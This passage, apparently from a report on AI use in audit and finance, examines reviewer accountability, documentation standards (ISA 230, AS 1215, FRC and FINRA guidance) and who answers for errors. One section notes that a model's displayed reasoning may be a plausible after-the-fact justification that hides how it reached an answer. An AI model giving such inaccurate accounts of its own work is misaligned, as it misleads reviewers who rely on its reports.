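Some critics regard the human reviewer mainly as a person to hold responsible when the system fails. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers, a human operator with little control absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the system and its makers. An analyst who has four minutes for each memo, no access to the loan agreement and a manager who dislikes delays is in that position. The analyst's signature identifies who should answer for a mistake but does little to make the memo more accurate.

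In the experiment by Wiles and colleagues, some reviewers shifted blame to the AI. In the survey that preceded it, 23% of managers worked for organisations that list AI agents on their organisation or workflow charts. For those managers, describing the author of the drafts as an "AI employee" instead of an AI tool lowered the F1 score from 0.44 to about 0.37. It also reduced the share of responsibility they assigned to themselves by 9 percentage points and increased the AI's share by 8. Their requests for another review rose from 50% to about 72%, even though an unnecessary request cost them money. One manager told the researchers that when the AI errs, "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology".

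The label had no significant effect on managers as a whole, and this subgroup was small, so the result needs to be replicated. If it holds, the reviewers who feel least responsible also check least well, even though they, unlike the AI, can be disciplined. Matthew Kropp, a co-author, told Fortune (2026) that "there can't actually be accountability for an AI".

The case for review is that even a mediocre reviewer removes errors that would otherwise reach a lender or an investor. The online workers caught most of the wrong digits, and the loan officers used facts that no document contained. Reviewers can help in these ways without being right most of the time. If a tool produces 1,000 memos and 50 are seriously wrong, a reviewer who catches 30% of those stops 15 bad memos. On large loans, the losses avoided could cover the reviewer's salary many times over.

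But the reviewer has now signed the other 35 bad memos. Review can therefore both protect clients and give the firm someone to blame, and the balance depends on conditions the firm controls. Reviewers who have time, the source documents and the authority to reject a memo can fairly be held responsible for the errors they miss. If the firm withholds any of these, the managers who designed the review are largely responsible. A bank that knows its reviewers catch 30% of planted errors and still describes every memo as "human-verified" has little excuse for blaming the analyst who signed a bad one.

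## Keeping records that let others check the work

A reviewer's signature is of little use to a later reader who cannot see what the reviewer approved. That reader may be next year's audit team, an inspector, or a lawyer in a dispute over a failed loan, and the person who ran the tool may have left by then. The record therefore has to show what the tool did, what people changed, and why someone accepted the result.

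### A completed record

In a hypothetical example, an auditor of the packaging company uses an AI tool to test whether the company stayed within its debt limit.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Purpose** | Test whether net debt was within 3.25 times EBITDA at 30 June 2026, as the loan agreement requires |
| **Tool and model version** | Loan terms tool 2.3, which the firm approved for this use on 4 August 2026; language model release of 15 July 2026 |
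| **Settings** | Temperature 0; internet search off; calculator on; three runs |
| **Prompt** | "Calculate net debt divided by EBITDA, using the loan agreement's definitions. Cite a passage for every figure." (Firm prompt P-114, unedited) |
| **Source versions** | Draft accounts, version 3, 7 September 2026; loan agreement of 12 May 2023. Digital fingerprints of both files attached |
| **Output** | Runs 1 and 3: ratio of 3.0, within the limit. Run 2: ratio of 3.4, above the limit. Full text of all three attached |
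| **Checks run** | Traced net debt (£183.6m), leases (£24.5m) and EBITDA (£61.2m) to the accounts. Read the agreement's definitions: debt includes leases. Recalculated (183.6 + 24.5) / 61.2 = 3.4 |
| **Changes made** | Rejected runs 1 and 3, which left out the leases. Deleted the draft's statement that the company complied |
| **Preparer and date** | A. Shah, 14 September 2026 |
| **Reviewer and date** | M. Evans, 16 September 2026. Read the agreement before seeing the ratio |
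| **Conclusion** | The company exceeded its limit. Referred to the engagement partner, because the breach may affect how the accounts present the loan |
| **Not checked** | The agreement's other limits; whether the lender has waived the breach |

A stranger can follow the ratio from the documents to the conclusion without running the tool. If someone later finds a fault in version 2.3, the firm can search its records for every other audit that used that version. The two rejected runs are worth keeping because they show that the tool left out leases in two of three attempts. A record containing only the final ratio of 3.4 would make the tool look more reliable than it was.

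### The experienced-auditor test

ISA 230, the international standard on audit documentation, requires records that would let an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit understand the procedures, the evidence and the important judgements. Its UK version binds UK auditors. In the US, the PCAOB's *AS 1215*, which is also binding, sets nearly the same test. A reader who knows auditing and has studied the company's industry must be able to tell from the records who did the work, who reviewed it and when. According to the PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 3*, the board's original proposal adapted this test from the US General Accounting Office's documentation standard for government audits.

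Several requirements of AS 1215 matter for AI-assisted work, although the standard does not mention prompts or models. One is that auditors must identify the documents they inspect. For a conventional sample, a rule such as "every 40th invoice, starting with number 452" is enough, because anyone can apply it again and get the same invoices. A language model that picks out risky contracts may pick different ones next time, so the file needs the list of contracts as well as the selection criteria.

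Auditors must also keep information they find that contradicts their final conclusion on a significant matter. ISA 230 similarly requires them to document how they dealt with the inconsistency. If two of three runs had shown no breach and the auditor had accepted that result, the auditor would still have to keep the other run and record the reason for rejecting it.

If a gap in the file suggests that someone skipped a procedure, the PCAOB requires the auditor to have other persuasive evidence that it was done, and an oral explanation alone is not enough.

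Some auditors think inspectors already care too much about paperwork. Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* quotes a May 2026 letter in which RSM US asked for inspections that look at judgement in critical areas and not just at "documentation formalities". The complaint is fair when an auditor has traced every figure to its source but forgotten to record the model version. It is much weaker when the auditor did not record why they accepted one output over another, because that reason is the judgement RSM wants inspectors to look at.

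### Fourteen days to close the file

In May 2024 the PCAOB cut the time US auditors have to assemble the final audit file from 45 days after the release of the audit report to 14. The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules on General Responsibilities of the Auditor* (2024) gives the PCAOB's reasons: electronic files take less time to assemble than paper ones, a shorter period leaves less opportunity to alter files improperly, and inspections can start sooner.

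The shorter period is already in force. For firms that issued audit reports on more than 100 companies in 2024, it applies to fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2024, so their first calendar-year audits under it were those for 2025. It applies to all other firms one year later. The PCAOB's current agenda, *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities*, lists no project to change the deadline, though staff plan guidance on auditors' use of AI. The PCAOB's amendments to AS 1215 that take effect on 15 December 2026 only update the title of another standard and adjust some wording.

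If a firm releases its report on 26 February 2027, it must close the file within 14 days, by 12 March. The old limit would have given it until 12 April. The team must finish its procedures and reviews before it releases the report, so it can use the 14 days only for filing, not to check an AI output for the first time. After the file closes, the firm may not delete anything, but it may add material if it records the date, the name of the person who prepared the addition and the reason for it. It must keep the file for seven years.

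The PCAOB (2026) shortened the retention period for documentation of a firm's quality control system from seven years to five, effective 15 December, and the SEC approved the change in November. A firm that keeps its test results for an AI tool only in those records might destroy them while it must still keep audit files that refer to them. It should keep the tool's approval record for as long as it must keep the last file that depends on it.

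### The FRC's division between firm and file

An audit team using an AI tool on one company's audit shouldn't have to document how the firm built the tool. The FRC's first guidance on AI in audit, published on 26 June 2025, divides the documentation between a central record and the individual audit file (FRC, 2025).

| The firm keeps centrally | The team puts on the audit file |
|---|---|
| What the tool does and the technology behind it | A brief description and the reason for using it on this audit |
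| When its use is appropriate | How this audit met those criteria, including how the team ensured complete and accurate data |
| How the firm developed and tested it, and what data it used | The data and any prompts the team entered, and any settings it changed |
| When the firm approved and retired each version | The version used |
| Evidence of approval, if it covers every audit | Evidence of approval, if it covers only this one |
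| Training materials and how users can understand the results | How the team used the output to reach a conclusion or plan further work |

The more widely a firm uses a tool, the more of the documentation the FRC expects in the central record. If the audit software allows only the latest approved version of a tool to run, the firm can document that control once instead of recording the version number in each file. A team that runs a tool several times uses professional judgement to decide whether to document key aspects of every run or only the last.

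The table covers tools that perform audit procedures. Other tools, such as a chatbot that answers questions about the firm's methods, may need no documentation on the audit file, provided an experienced auditor could understand the audit without it. This seems right for the chatbot but is harder to defend for another of the FRC's examples in this category, a tool that looks for omissions in the team's work, because a reviewer who relied on it may have looked less carefully.

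The central record is harder to complete for bought-in tools. The firm may have to rely on an independent assurance report instead of its own knowledge of how the supplier built the tool. Some suppliers update a tool continuously without version numbers, so the firm documents how it makes sure the tool remains suitable. For example, it could regularly retest the tool on a fixed set of cases and record the date of each test in place of a version number. ICAEW's *FRC publishes landmark guidance on the uses of AI for audit* notes that the guidance also shows suppliers what regulators expect of their customers, which may help a small firm when it asks a supplier for information about a tool.

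None of this is binding, and inspectors assess UK firms only against the quality management and auditing standards. The FRC wants documentation to be proportionate, because too much of it takes time away from the audit.

### Prompt and output logs at US broker-dealers

Broker-dealers have a different kind of binding duty, which depends mostly on what a document is and who receives it. SEC Rule 17a-4 requires them to keep communications about their business for at least three years. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that oversees them, requires them to keep records under its own rules for six years when no other period is stated.

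These rules apply whether a person or a model wrote the text. *FINRA highlights trends and risks in member firms use of GenAI* (Plyler, 2025) explains that a chatbot's output may count as correspondence, a retail communication or an institutional communication, depending on its audience and distribution. For example, an AI-written market summary sent to ten retail clients is correspondence, but one sent to 30 retail clients within 30 days is a retail communication, which has different review and retention requirements.

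It is less clear whether firms must keep internal prompts and drafts. FINRA's *GenAI*, a section of its 2026 oversight report, suggests that firms may store logs of prompts and outputs, track which model version they used and when, and consider how to track an agent's actions and decisions. FINRA offers these as points to consider and does not say that firms must keep every prompt. But a firm that logs nothing will find it hard to show how an unsupported growth forecast got into a client's report.

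Logging works only if staff use tools the firm can log. An analyst who drafts research in a personal chatbot account leaves the firm with the finished text and no record of the prompt. Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) advises firms to train staff and give them approved tools, partly to reduce the use of personal accounts. FINRA has since published its 2027 report, and Almazora (2026) reports in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* that FINRA wants brokers to tighten their controls on AI.

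### Why a rerun may give a different answer

It might seem enough to save the prompt and run it again if anyone asks. But a language model usually chooses each fragment of text partly at random. It gives every possible next fragment a score *z*, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = e^(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ e^(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

*T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects the choice. If two candidates score 2 and 1, the model picks the first 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, and 88% of the time at 0.5. At a temperature of 0, the software picks the candidate with the highest score.

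Even that doesn't guarantee the same text. Computers round decimals, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions, and that order can change with the number of other requests the supplier's machines are processing. The differences are tiny, but when two fragments are almost tied, they can change which one the model picks, and the text after it may then change too. If each of 500 fragments has a 99.9% chance of coming out the same, the whole text will match only 61% of the time.

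Over seven years, the supplier will probably withdraw the model, and the firm may replace the search component or load new documents. Nobody will then be able to recreate the original output, so the firm has to save it when the model produces it.

A later reader can still repeat the checks, because dividing 208.1 by 61.2 always gives 3.4. Repeating the checks also provides better evidence than rerunning the analysis, which could repeat the original error.

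### Why the model's explanation is not proof

Many tools display reasoning alongside an answer, but that reasoning may not show how the tool reached the answer. The model generated that text too, and it may be a plausible justification for an answer that depended on something else. For example, a tool might attribute a "moderate" risk rating to a borrower's reliance on one customer when it had in fact copied the rating from last year's memo.

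The FRC accepts that explanations of complex models may be approximate or constructed after the event, showing how inputs affect outputs rather than how the model works inside. Its example is a tool that looks for unusual entries in a retailer's ledger and indicates which features made each one stand out. The tool flags some entries because their values are unusual for entries with that description. The auditors find that these values are correct, which suggests that the odd entries may be unflagged ones with the same description. They examine those too and find that the descriptions are wrong but the transactions are genuine. They conclude from this follow-up, not from the tool's explanation, that none of the entries is fraudulent.

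A firm can also test the tool's explanation for a rating. If the tool attributes the rating to the large customer, the firm can remove that customer from a copy of the documents and run the tool on that copy several times. If the rating never changes, that suggests the customer was not the reason, or at least not the only one.

FINRA warns that agents' complicated, multi-step reasoning can make their results hard to trace, so agents need a second kind of record. Ordinary software should log each file the agent opened, each calculation it requested and each value it received. If the agent's account mentions the loan agreement but the log doesn't show that it opened the file, the reviewer should rely on the log.

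### Confidentiality and cost

A full log can become a second, less secure copy of the client's files. A prompt may contain a borrower's entire accounts or a payroll list, and the engineers who maintain the tool may be able to read it. UK data protection law forbids keeping personal data for longer than necessary, while audit rules require firms to keep their files for years. Those rules justify keeping the evidence behind a conclusion, but not keeping employees' salaries in a log that engineers use to fix software faults.

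Storing each source document once, under restricted access, removes much of the conflict. The log then only has to include the passage codes and the file's digital fingerprint. The firm must still keep the document, since a fingerprint can confirm that a copy is genuine but cannot restore a deleted file. The firm can keep technical logs for a much shorter time if nobody relied on them.

Automatic deletion can also remove records too early. If a supplier erases prompts and outputs after 30 days, an audit team that plans its work in October will lose the planning outputs long before it closes the file in March. The team should save outputs to the file on the day it uses them.

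Keeping records takes little storage but can take a lot of staff time. A firm that runs 4,000 AI-assisted procedures a year and keeps five megabytes for each would need 20 gigabytes of storage. If staff spend ten minutes writing up each procedure, they will spend about 667 hours a year on records. Software can record the versions, settings, prompt, source codes and times automatically, so staff only need to write down the checks, the changes and the conclusion. They can also write less when the tool is less important to the work. For example, if an auditor uses a chatbot to research a company's market and checks every statement against the cited sources, the FRC accepts that the file may need to contain less about the chatbot.

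## Who answers for errors in company accounts and audits

A company's managers and directors answer for its accounts, and its auditors answer for their opinion on those accounts. If an AI tool misreads a contract, both groups may have relied on it, but neither can defend itself by blaming the other. Each person involved has a different duty, so the same faulty output can leave one of them in breach but not another.

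### The accountant who used the tool

Responsibility usually starts with the finance employee who asked an AI tool for a figure and put it in the ledger or draft report. That person answers to their employer and, if they are a qualified accountant, to a professional body as well.

The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) writes the ethical code on which most of these bodies base their own. The Code binds accountants once their professional body or national regulator adopts it. Since December 2024 it has explicitly covered the output of technology. An accountant working in a company who intends to use such output must use professional judgement to decide what steps, if any, to take first. An accountant in public practice, including an auditor, must decide whether the output is appropriate for the intended purpose. The Code also treats undue reliance on technology as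 a threat to objectivity, alongside bias and conflicts of interest.

Under the words "if any", an accountant may do very little when the output hardly matters. For anything important, the Code lists factors to weigh, including how far the accountant will rely on the output, whether anyone has tested the tool for this purpose, whether the inputs were suitable, and whether the accountant can understand and explain the tool or can reach an expert who does. An accountant therefore doesn't have to know how a language model works, but one who uses it for a material figure without asking whether anybody has tested it would struggle to show professional judgement.

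In June 2026 the CCAB, the umbrella group for UK and Irish accountancy bodies, published a draft statement applying these principles to AI. According to ACCA, the threats it identifies include an accountant relying on a tool to save money at the expense of quality, and a firm having to review the work of an AI system that it helped to design. The second threat would arise if an audit firm built a client's revenue tool and then audited the revenue. The statement's core message is that AI does not reduce an accountant's personal responsibility, though as a consultation draft it created no new duties.

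### The finance chief and the board

Under the UK's Companies Act 2006, directors must not approve accounts unless they are satisfied that the accounts give a true and fair view. A director who knows that the accounts break the Act's requirements, or is reckless about whether they do, commits an offence by failing to take reasonable steps to stop their approval. The Act also requires directors to use reasonable care, skill and diligence, judged by their role and any special knowledge they have. A finance director with an accounting qualification therefore has to meet a higher standard than a director who runs the factories.

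No UK court seems to have decided what this means for accounts that an AI tool helped to draft, but an Australian court has ruled on directors who relied on other people's drafts. In 2011 it found that the directors of Centro, a shopping-centre group, had breached their duties by approving accounts that showed about A$1.5 billion of short-term debt as long-term. The directors had relied on finance staff and on the auditor, PwC, who had all missed the error. The judge held that the directors knew enough about the debts to have noticed it if they had read the accounts carefully. The decision doesn't bind a UK court, but its reasoning is easy to apply to AI-drafted accounts, because a director who knows that a large loan falls due in March should notice when a draft shows it as due in two years, whether a person or a model wrote the draft.

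Directors can ask about AI drafting only if they know it is happening, and the FRC's survey of corporate reporting suggested that senior staff often don't. The UK Corporate Governance Code may lead more boards to find out. For financial years starting in 2026 or later, boards that follow the Code must declare whether the company's material controls worked effectively at the year end. The Code isn't law, and a listed company may depart from it if it explains why. But a board whose revenue figures pass through an AI tool will find it hard to make the declaration without asking who checks that tool.

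### What US executives sign

US law makes the chief executive and chief financial officer (CFO) of a public company responsible for its financial reports. Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires both to sign a certification with each annual and quarterly report. They certify that they have read the report, that to their knowledge it contains no materially false or misleading statement, and that the financial statements fairly present the company's position. They also certify that they are responsible for the company's disclosure controls, have evaluated them, and have told the auditors and the audit committee about any significant weaknesses.

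The phrase about knowledge protects an officer who honestly didn't know that a figure was wrong, but not one who certified controls that nobody had evaluated. For AI-drafted figures, the statements about controls are probably riskier to sign, because an officer can be unaware of a bad accrual and still have made a false statement about how the company catches such errors.

Section 906 of the same Act makes it a crime for an officer to certify a report knowing that it doesn't comply. The maximum penalty is a $1 million fine and ten years in prison, or $5 million and twenty years if the false certification is wilful. An officer who unknowingly relied on the tool's errors would not face either penalty.

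However, officers can lose money without being at fault. A rule that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2022 requires companies listed in the US to recover bonuses that executives received because of figures that later turned out to be wrong. If a CFO received $500,000 for reaching a profit target and the corrected profit would have earned $300,000, the company must take back the unearned $200,000, even if an undetectable software fault caused the error.

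### When the basis is good enough

An officer who certifies figures needs some reason to believe them. Sampath (2026), in *When AI Writes the Number, Who Has a Reasonable Basis to Certify*, argues that AI removes part of that reason. When people prepared a figure, the officer relied on a chain of colleagues who could each explain their judgement, but a language model can't explain itself to an auditor or give evidence in court. Sampath manages finance projects at a Big Four consulting firm, and the article is an opinion, not a legal authority.

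The gap that Sampath describes is real, but better evidence about a company's controls can fill much of it. Ordinary accounting software has posted entries without human judgement for decades, and executives have certified the results. They could do so because companies tested the software's controls and because such software treats the same kind of transaction the same way every time. An auditor can often test an automated control on one transaction and infer that it works on the rest. A language model may handle two similar invoices differently, so one good result is much weaker evidence about the next.

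A control can also work as designed and still give an officer little assurance. In one of Sampath's client projects, an automated workflow approved payments that met every threshold in the system, but it did not test the underlying payment data, which was wrong, so suppliers received too much or too little. Those payments then passed through the ledger into the figures that an officer would certify.

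Suppose a US company's AI tool proposes 600 accruals at the end of a quarter, totalling $30 million, and the CFO regards an error of $2 million as material. Staff check the 90 accruals above $100,000, which total $24 million. The other 510 total $6 million, so their combined error would be material only if a third of that amount were overstatement. The CFO can reasonably accept that risk without asking anyone to explain each entry.

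The same reasoning doesn't work for accruals that are too small. An accrual that the tool put at $15,000 might really be $1.5 million, and one that it never proposed isn't on the list. Staff would have to look for these errors elsewhere, such as in invoices received and payments made after the quarter ended. A CFO who knows that somebody did this, and what they found, has a much better basis for signing than one who knows only that a person "reviewed the AI's work".

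Somebody in finance also has to set the limits. Sampath reports that when auditors ask who monitors a tool that proposes accruals, finance often sends them to IT, IT sends them to the supplier, and they get no usable answer. IT can run the software, but it can't decide what size of accrual is reasonable or how closely a person should look at a large payment. If those limits are the supplier's default settings, the officer is certifying figures that depend on choices nobody in finance made.

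### The engagement partner and the team

ISA (UK) 220, which binds UK auditors, makes the engagement partner responsible for the overall quality of the audit. The partner must be involved enough throughout the work to judge whether the team's important decisions and conclusions are right. The partner can delegate tasks, including review, but remains responsible for the outcome. The partner must also be satisfied that the team has suitable resources, including technology, and uses them properly.

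Two binding PCAOB standards cover responsibility and care in US audits. AS 1201 makes the partner responsible for the engagement and for supervising the people on it. For financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2024, AS 1000 requires every auditor to use due professional care, including reasonable diligence and professional scepticism. It also defines the goal as reasonable assurance, which is a high level of assurance but not a guarantee.

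None of these standards treats software as a member of the team. If an agent matches invoices to payments, the matching counts as the work of the auditor who ran it, and the manager must review it as usual. A junior auditor who uses an agent is still responsible for that work.

Under ISA 220, an audit team may ordinarily depend on the firm's policies and procedures, so the partner doesn't have to re-examine everything the firm has already approved. The team may not depend on them if its own experience suggests that they won't work on this audit, or if information from the firm or elsewhere casts doubt on them. For example, a partner can accept that the firm tested a tool properly, but not after a manager reports that the tool has just missed three leases.

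### The audit firm and its supplier

The partner can rely on the firm's approval because the firm has its own duty under ISQM (UK) 1, which covers both the tools it bought and those it built. The firm's chief executive or managing partner has ultimate responsibility for the whole system of quality management. The firm must evaluate the system at least once a year and look for the causes of any deficiency it finds.

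The US equivalent, QC 1000, takes effect on 15 December 2026, and the older quality control standards apply until then. The PCAOB adopted QC 1000 in May 2024 and later postponed it by a year (PCAOB, 2025). The PCAOB amended the standard in September 2026, and the SEC approved the amendments on 2 November (Bramwell, 2026).

Several of the amendments affect how a firm would deal with a faulty AI tool. According to the PCAOB, a firm that finds a deficiency in one audit has to consider whether other audits have the same problem only if the deficiency led, or could lead, to insufficient evidence or a wrong overall conclusion. A tool's error in dating a working paper wouldn't meet that test, but its failure to notice refund clauses probably would, and the firm would then have to look at every audit where the clauses might matter. The firm may also count its other safeguards when it decides whether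 its quality system is deficient, so a tool's weakness may not be a deficiency in the system if reviewers reliably catch what the tool misses.

The PCAOB also dropped a requirement that firms auditing more than 100 companies appoint an independent outsider to examine how they judge their own quality systems. Critics included Jeffrey Mahoney, a member of the PCAOB's investor advisory group, who wrote that some form of independent challenge was critical. Ho's *PCAOB scales back quality control standard following audit firm criticism* reports that the PCAOB's chairman, Jim Logothetis, replied that the outsider would have had little independence in practice, since the firm would choose and pay that person and could remove them. George Botic, a board member, voted for the amendments but doubted that the cost was a serious problem for the five largest firms.

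Logothetis's concern about who pays the reviewer is reasonable, but it supports giving the reviewer better protection as much as it supports having no reviewer. Without a reviewer, the evidence that a firm's AI tools are good enough comes mainly from the firm itself, at least until an inspection.

Neither the FRC nor the PCAOB can discipline a software company for selling a poor model to an auditor. The supplier answers to the auditor under their contract, which may limit what the auditor can recover.

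### What the regulators have said

When the FRC published its guidance in March 2026, it said that regulatory accountability for deploying AI tools and for audit quality "remains unchanged" and rests with firms and Responsible Individuals, the people licensed to sign audit reports in the UK. The FRC said this accountability comes from the auditing standards, so it is binding even though the guidance isn't. The law firm Kingsley Napley (2026) identifies the standards as ISQM (UK) 1 and ISA (UK) 220.

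The PCAOB has made similar points in speeches but has published less about generative AI. In July 2024 its staff reported on conversations with audit firms, which were then using generative AI mainly for administration and research. People still cite that report, but it describes the period before KPMG tested AI agents in a trial audit of a large listed company.

Three PCAOB board members spoke about AI in November 2025. King & Spalding's *PCAOB SEIAG Meeting Highlights* (2025) summarised their message as a "human-in-the-lead" model in which due care, scepticism, independence and accountability are not negotiable. A week later, one of them, Christina Ho, said the board had fallen behind the technology. According to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances* (2025), Ho wanted clear, principles-based guidance on validating models, documenting their use and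 controlling quality.

Logothetis, who became PCAOB chairman in February 2026, is optimistic about AI but thinks it can do only part of an auditor's job (Hood, *PCAOB's Logothetis*, September 2026). CalCPA describes a formal process that the PCAOB's chief auditor is setting up to answer firms' new questions about AI. For now, firms assume that existing standards allow them to use it. The PCAOB has not formally confirmed this, so a firm that turns out to be wrong can't defend itself by saying the regulator approved.

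### No case yet turns on AI output

Neither the FRC nor the PCAOB appears to have disciplined anyone in 2025 or 2026 because an auditor relied on faulty AI output. No US executive appears to have faced charges for certifying incorrect figures produced by an AI tool. The FRC said its March guidance was not a response to deficiencies it had identified in audits.

The closest thing to an exception is PCAOB inspectors' criticism of firms that poorly documented their AI searches of ledger entries. CalCPA reports this criticism without naming any of the inspection reports, and these would be faults in the audit file. CalCPA also describes a PCAOB board member's worry that inspectors might demand so much documentation that an AI procedure becomes harder to defend than an ordinary sample.

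Inspection results don't show whether AI caused audit errors. PCAOB (2026) found serious deficiencies in three of the 64 Deloitte audits it reviewed in 2025, and a separate PCAOB (2026) report found them in six of 64 at PwC. Both reports describe the deficiencies by the kind of audit work that fell short, such as testing controls, so an AI fault could have caused one without being mentioned. EY told CFO Dive that its 2025 inspection results don't reflect its generative and agentic AI, which came too late to affect them.

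The lack of cases is weak evidence that the tools are safe, because disciplinary cases often take years and US enforcement slowed in 2025. Cornerstone Research counted 28 PCAOB auditing cases that year before the previous chair left in July and five afterward.

Enforcement may now increase. Accounting Today's *SEC targets auditing 'bad actors' with new enforcement team* describes an SEC team that will pursue auditors directly. Prickett (2026) reported in *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct* that the PCAOB set up five specialist enforcement units in November 2026. According to CPA Practice Advisor (2026), one of them is called "super intelligence", a term the PCAOB may be using to mean AI, as the OCC does.

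Some cases that sound relevant do not concern errors in accounts or audits. In 2025 the PCAOB fined the Dutch firms of Deloitte, EY and PwC a total of $8.5 million because staff had shared answers to internal training tests. Newspapers reported in early 2026 that KPMG Australia had fined one of its own partners A$10,000 for using AI to cheat in a test about AI. These fines were for dishonesty in tests, and no audit depended on the answers. The SEC has also brought "AI-washing" cases over companies' exaggerated claims about their use of AI. Big Four firms withdrew some reports because of invented references, but those reports were not audit opinions.

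### One missed misstatement

No case has been decided yet, so an invented example is the easiest way to show the rules. An equipment maker has 1,000 sales contracts. Forty of them use a reseller's template that lets the customer return the equipment for "credit on surrender", which is in effect a refund. The company's AI tool omits this clause from its summaries, and an accountant books all the revenue at once. This records £65,000 too early on each of the forty contracts, overstating revenue by £2.6 million. The auditors have set materiality at £2 million.

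The audit firm uses a tool like the one in the FRC's example, which scores every contract for risk and selects the highest scorers for testing. This tool also fails to recognise "credit on surrender", perhaps because it uses the same underlying model as the company's tool. None of the forty is among the 50 contracts it selects. The firm has certified the tool, the team follows the method exactly, and the partner signs a clean opinion. A year later the company corrects its accounts.

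| Who | Likely position | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| **Finance employee** | Answers to the employer, and possibly to a professional body, for booking revenue from a summary | The company told staff to rely on the summaries |
| **CFO** | Answers for the controls over revenue, but did not knowingly approve false accounts | Staff had warned that the tool missed refund terms |
| **Directors** | Probably no breach if they asked sensible questions about revenue | They knew that resellers could return equipment |
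| **Audit team** | Probably no breach | Someone read one of the contracts, saw the clause and ignored it |
| **Engagement partner** | Answers for the opinion, but could depend on the firm's approval of the tool | The partner knew of similar misses on another audit |
| **Audit firm** | Most exposed, because it chose the method and tested the tool | Its tests covered refund clauses in many different wordings |
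| **Supplier** | Faces no audit regulator, and answers under its contract | It had promised a level of accuracy that the tool did not reach |

The firm's position depends on how well it tested the tool. Suppose 12 of its test contracts had refund clauses and the tool found every clause. Even if those 12 were chosen at random, the result would be consistent with a tool that misses up to 22% of such clauses. The example in the FRC's guidance includes tests on contracts that use different terminology. The guidance isn't binding, but an inspector applying ISQM (UK) 1 could reasonably ask why the firm did less.

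The comparison with the old method is also awkward for the firm, because a random sample of 50 contracts would have had an 88% chance of including at least one of the forty. An experienced auditor reading that contract might well have spotted the clause. The tool could be better than random sampling at finding most kinds of problem and still be much worse at finding this one.

The firm can fairly reply that an audit provides what the FRC calls "reasonable, not absolute, assurance". A missed misstatement doesn't prove that anyone broke a standard. The FRC must show a breach of a requirement before it can impose a sanction, but it doesn't need to show dishonesty.

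### Faults that nobody could see

Holding the partner responsible for the signed opinion may seem unfair, because the partner didn't build the tool, couldn't inspect the model, and followed a method under which nobody reviewed the classification of individual contracts. It looks like another case of the "moral crumple zone", in which the blame falls on whoever was nearest when the system failed.

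Under most of the rules, people are judged on what they did rather than how things turned out, which answers part of this objection. ISA 220 lets the partner depend on the firm's procedures unless there are warning signs. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act similarly protects supervisors at US audit firms when somebody under them breaks the rules, provided that the firm had procedures that could reasonably be expected to prevent and detect the breach, the supervisor followed them, and the supervisor had no reason to think that others weren't doing the same. Someone accountable for an audit therefore has to explain it, but a good explanation can be enough to avoid further action.

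This is less reassuring in practice than in principle. An investigation can take years and damage a career even if it finds nothing. Inspectors also know the outcome, which makes a missed clue look more obvious than it was. A partner can respond to a tool's weaknesses only if the firm discloses them, but most of the large UK firms the FRC reviewed left them off the certification form.

The objection is much weaker for the firm, because a fault that the audit team couldn't see may have been easy to find earlier. If the firm's method had required the team to read 20 of the 950 unselected contracts at random, the team would have had a 58% chance of reading at least one with the surrender clause. Over 50 such audits using the same tool on similar contracts, the firm would almost certainly have found the problem. Unlike an individual auditor, who sees one client, the firm sees the results from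 all of them and decides how much testing to pay for.

The PCAOB can sometimes hold a firm's leaders personally responsible, too. In 2024 it changed its rule on individuals who directly and substantially contribute to a firm's violation, so it can now act against them for negligence without having to show recklessness. A partner in charge of technology who skipped a test to meet a launch date could therefore face a greater risk of discipline than the partner who signed the opinion.

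Excusing everyone whenever a fault was hard to see would also reward firms for buying tools they can't examine and asking suppliers fewer questions. Under ISQM (UK) 1, a hidden fault doesn't excuse a firm that chose a tool without enough evidence that it was suitable, because that choice is itself a breach.

Some errors would still get past a firm that took every reasonable precaution. The tool might have found the refund clause in 500 varied test contracts, then missed it in a contract with wording nobody had anticipated. In that case the company has to correct its accounts and its executives may have to return part of their bonuses, but regulators may have no breach to punish.

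## Who answers for errors in investment research, financial advice and banking

Everyone who uses an audit opinion relies on the same signed document, but the rules that apply to other financial analysis can change as it passes from one person to another. Suppose an AI tool drafts two pages on the packaging company and overstates its revenue growth. An analyst might publish them as research, an adviser might use them to recommend the shares, and a bank might rely on them to make a loan.

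### The analyst who signs the research

Many investment analysts belong to CFA Institute, a global professional body whose standards of conduct bind its members and candidates for the CFA qualification. Standard V(A) requires diligence, independence and thoroughness, and a "reasonable and adequate basis" for every recommendation. The standards are not law, and the harshest penalty for breaking them is loss of membership and of the qualification.

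The Institute's guidance lets analysts rely on other people's research if they make reasonable efforts to check whether it is sound. Analysts who use a quantitative model must understand its assumptions and limits, but not every technical detail. The same approach suits an AI draft, so an analyst who uses one should know, for example, that the tool tends to leave out leases. A supplier's claim that 98% of the tool's statements are correct is not a reasonable basis for a recommendation that may depend on one of the incorrect statements.

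Standard IV(C) requires supervisors to make reasonable efforts to ensure that anyone under their authority follows the law and the standards. This duty covers people, not software, so the head of research supervises the analyst who used the tool. Under the guidance, members should also decline a supervisory role, in writing, if the firm's compliance system is too weak for them to do the job. A head of research who must approve 40 AI-written notes a day without access to the sources could reasonably decline on those grounds, though doing so takes some courage.

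In the US, the SEC's Regulation Analyst Certification, in force since 2003, also requires a broker-dealer's research report to include the analyst's certification that it accurately reflects their personal views. The analyst must disclose any pay linked to those views. The SEC introduced the rule after the dotcom crash, when it emerged that some analysts had privately scorned shares they recommended in public.

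An analyst who signs an AI-written note without reading it can't truthfully make this certification, even if every figure is right. An analyst who reads the note and agrees with it can, even after missing a wrong growth rate, because the certification is about honesty. Accuracy is covered by FINRA's Rule 2241, which requires firms that publish equity research to have written policies reasonably designed to ensure that the facts in it come from reliable information and that each rating or price target has a reasonable basis.

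### US broker-dealers

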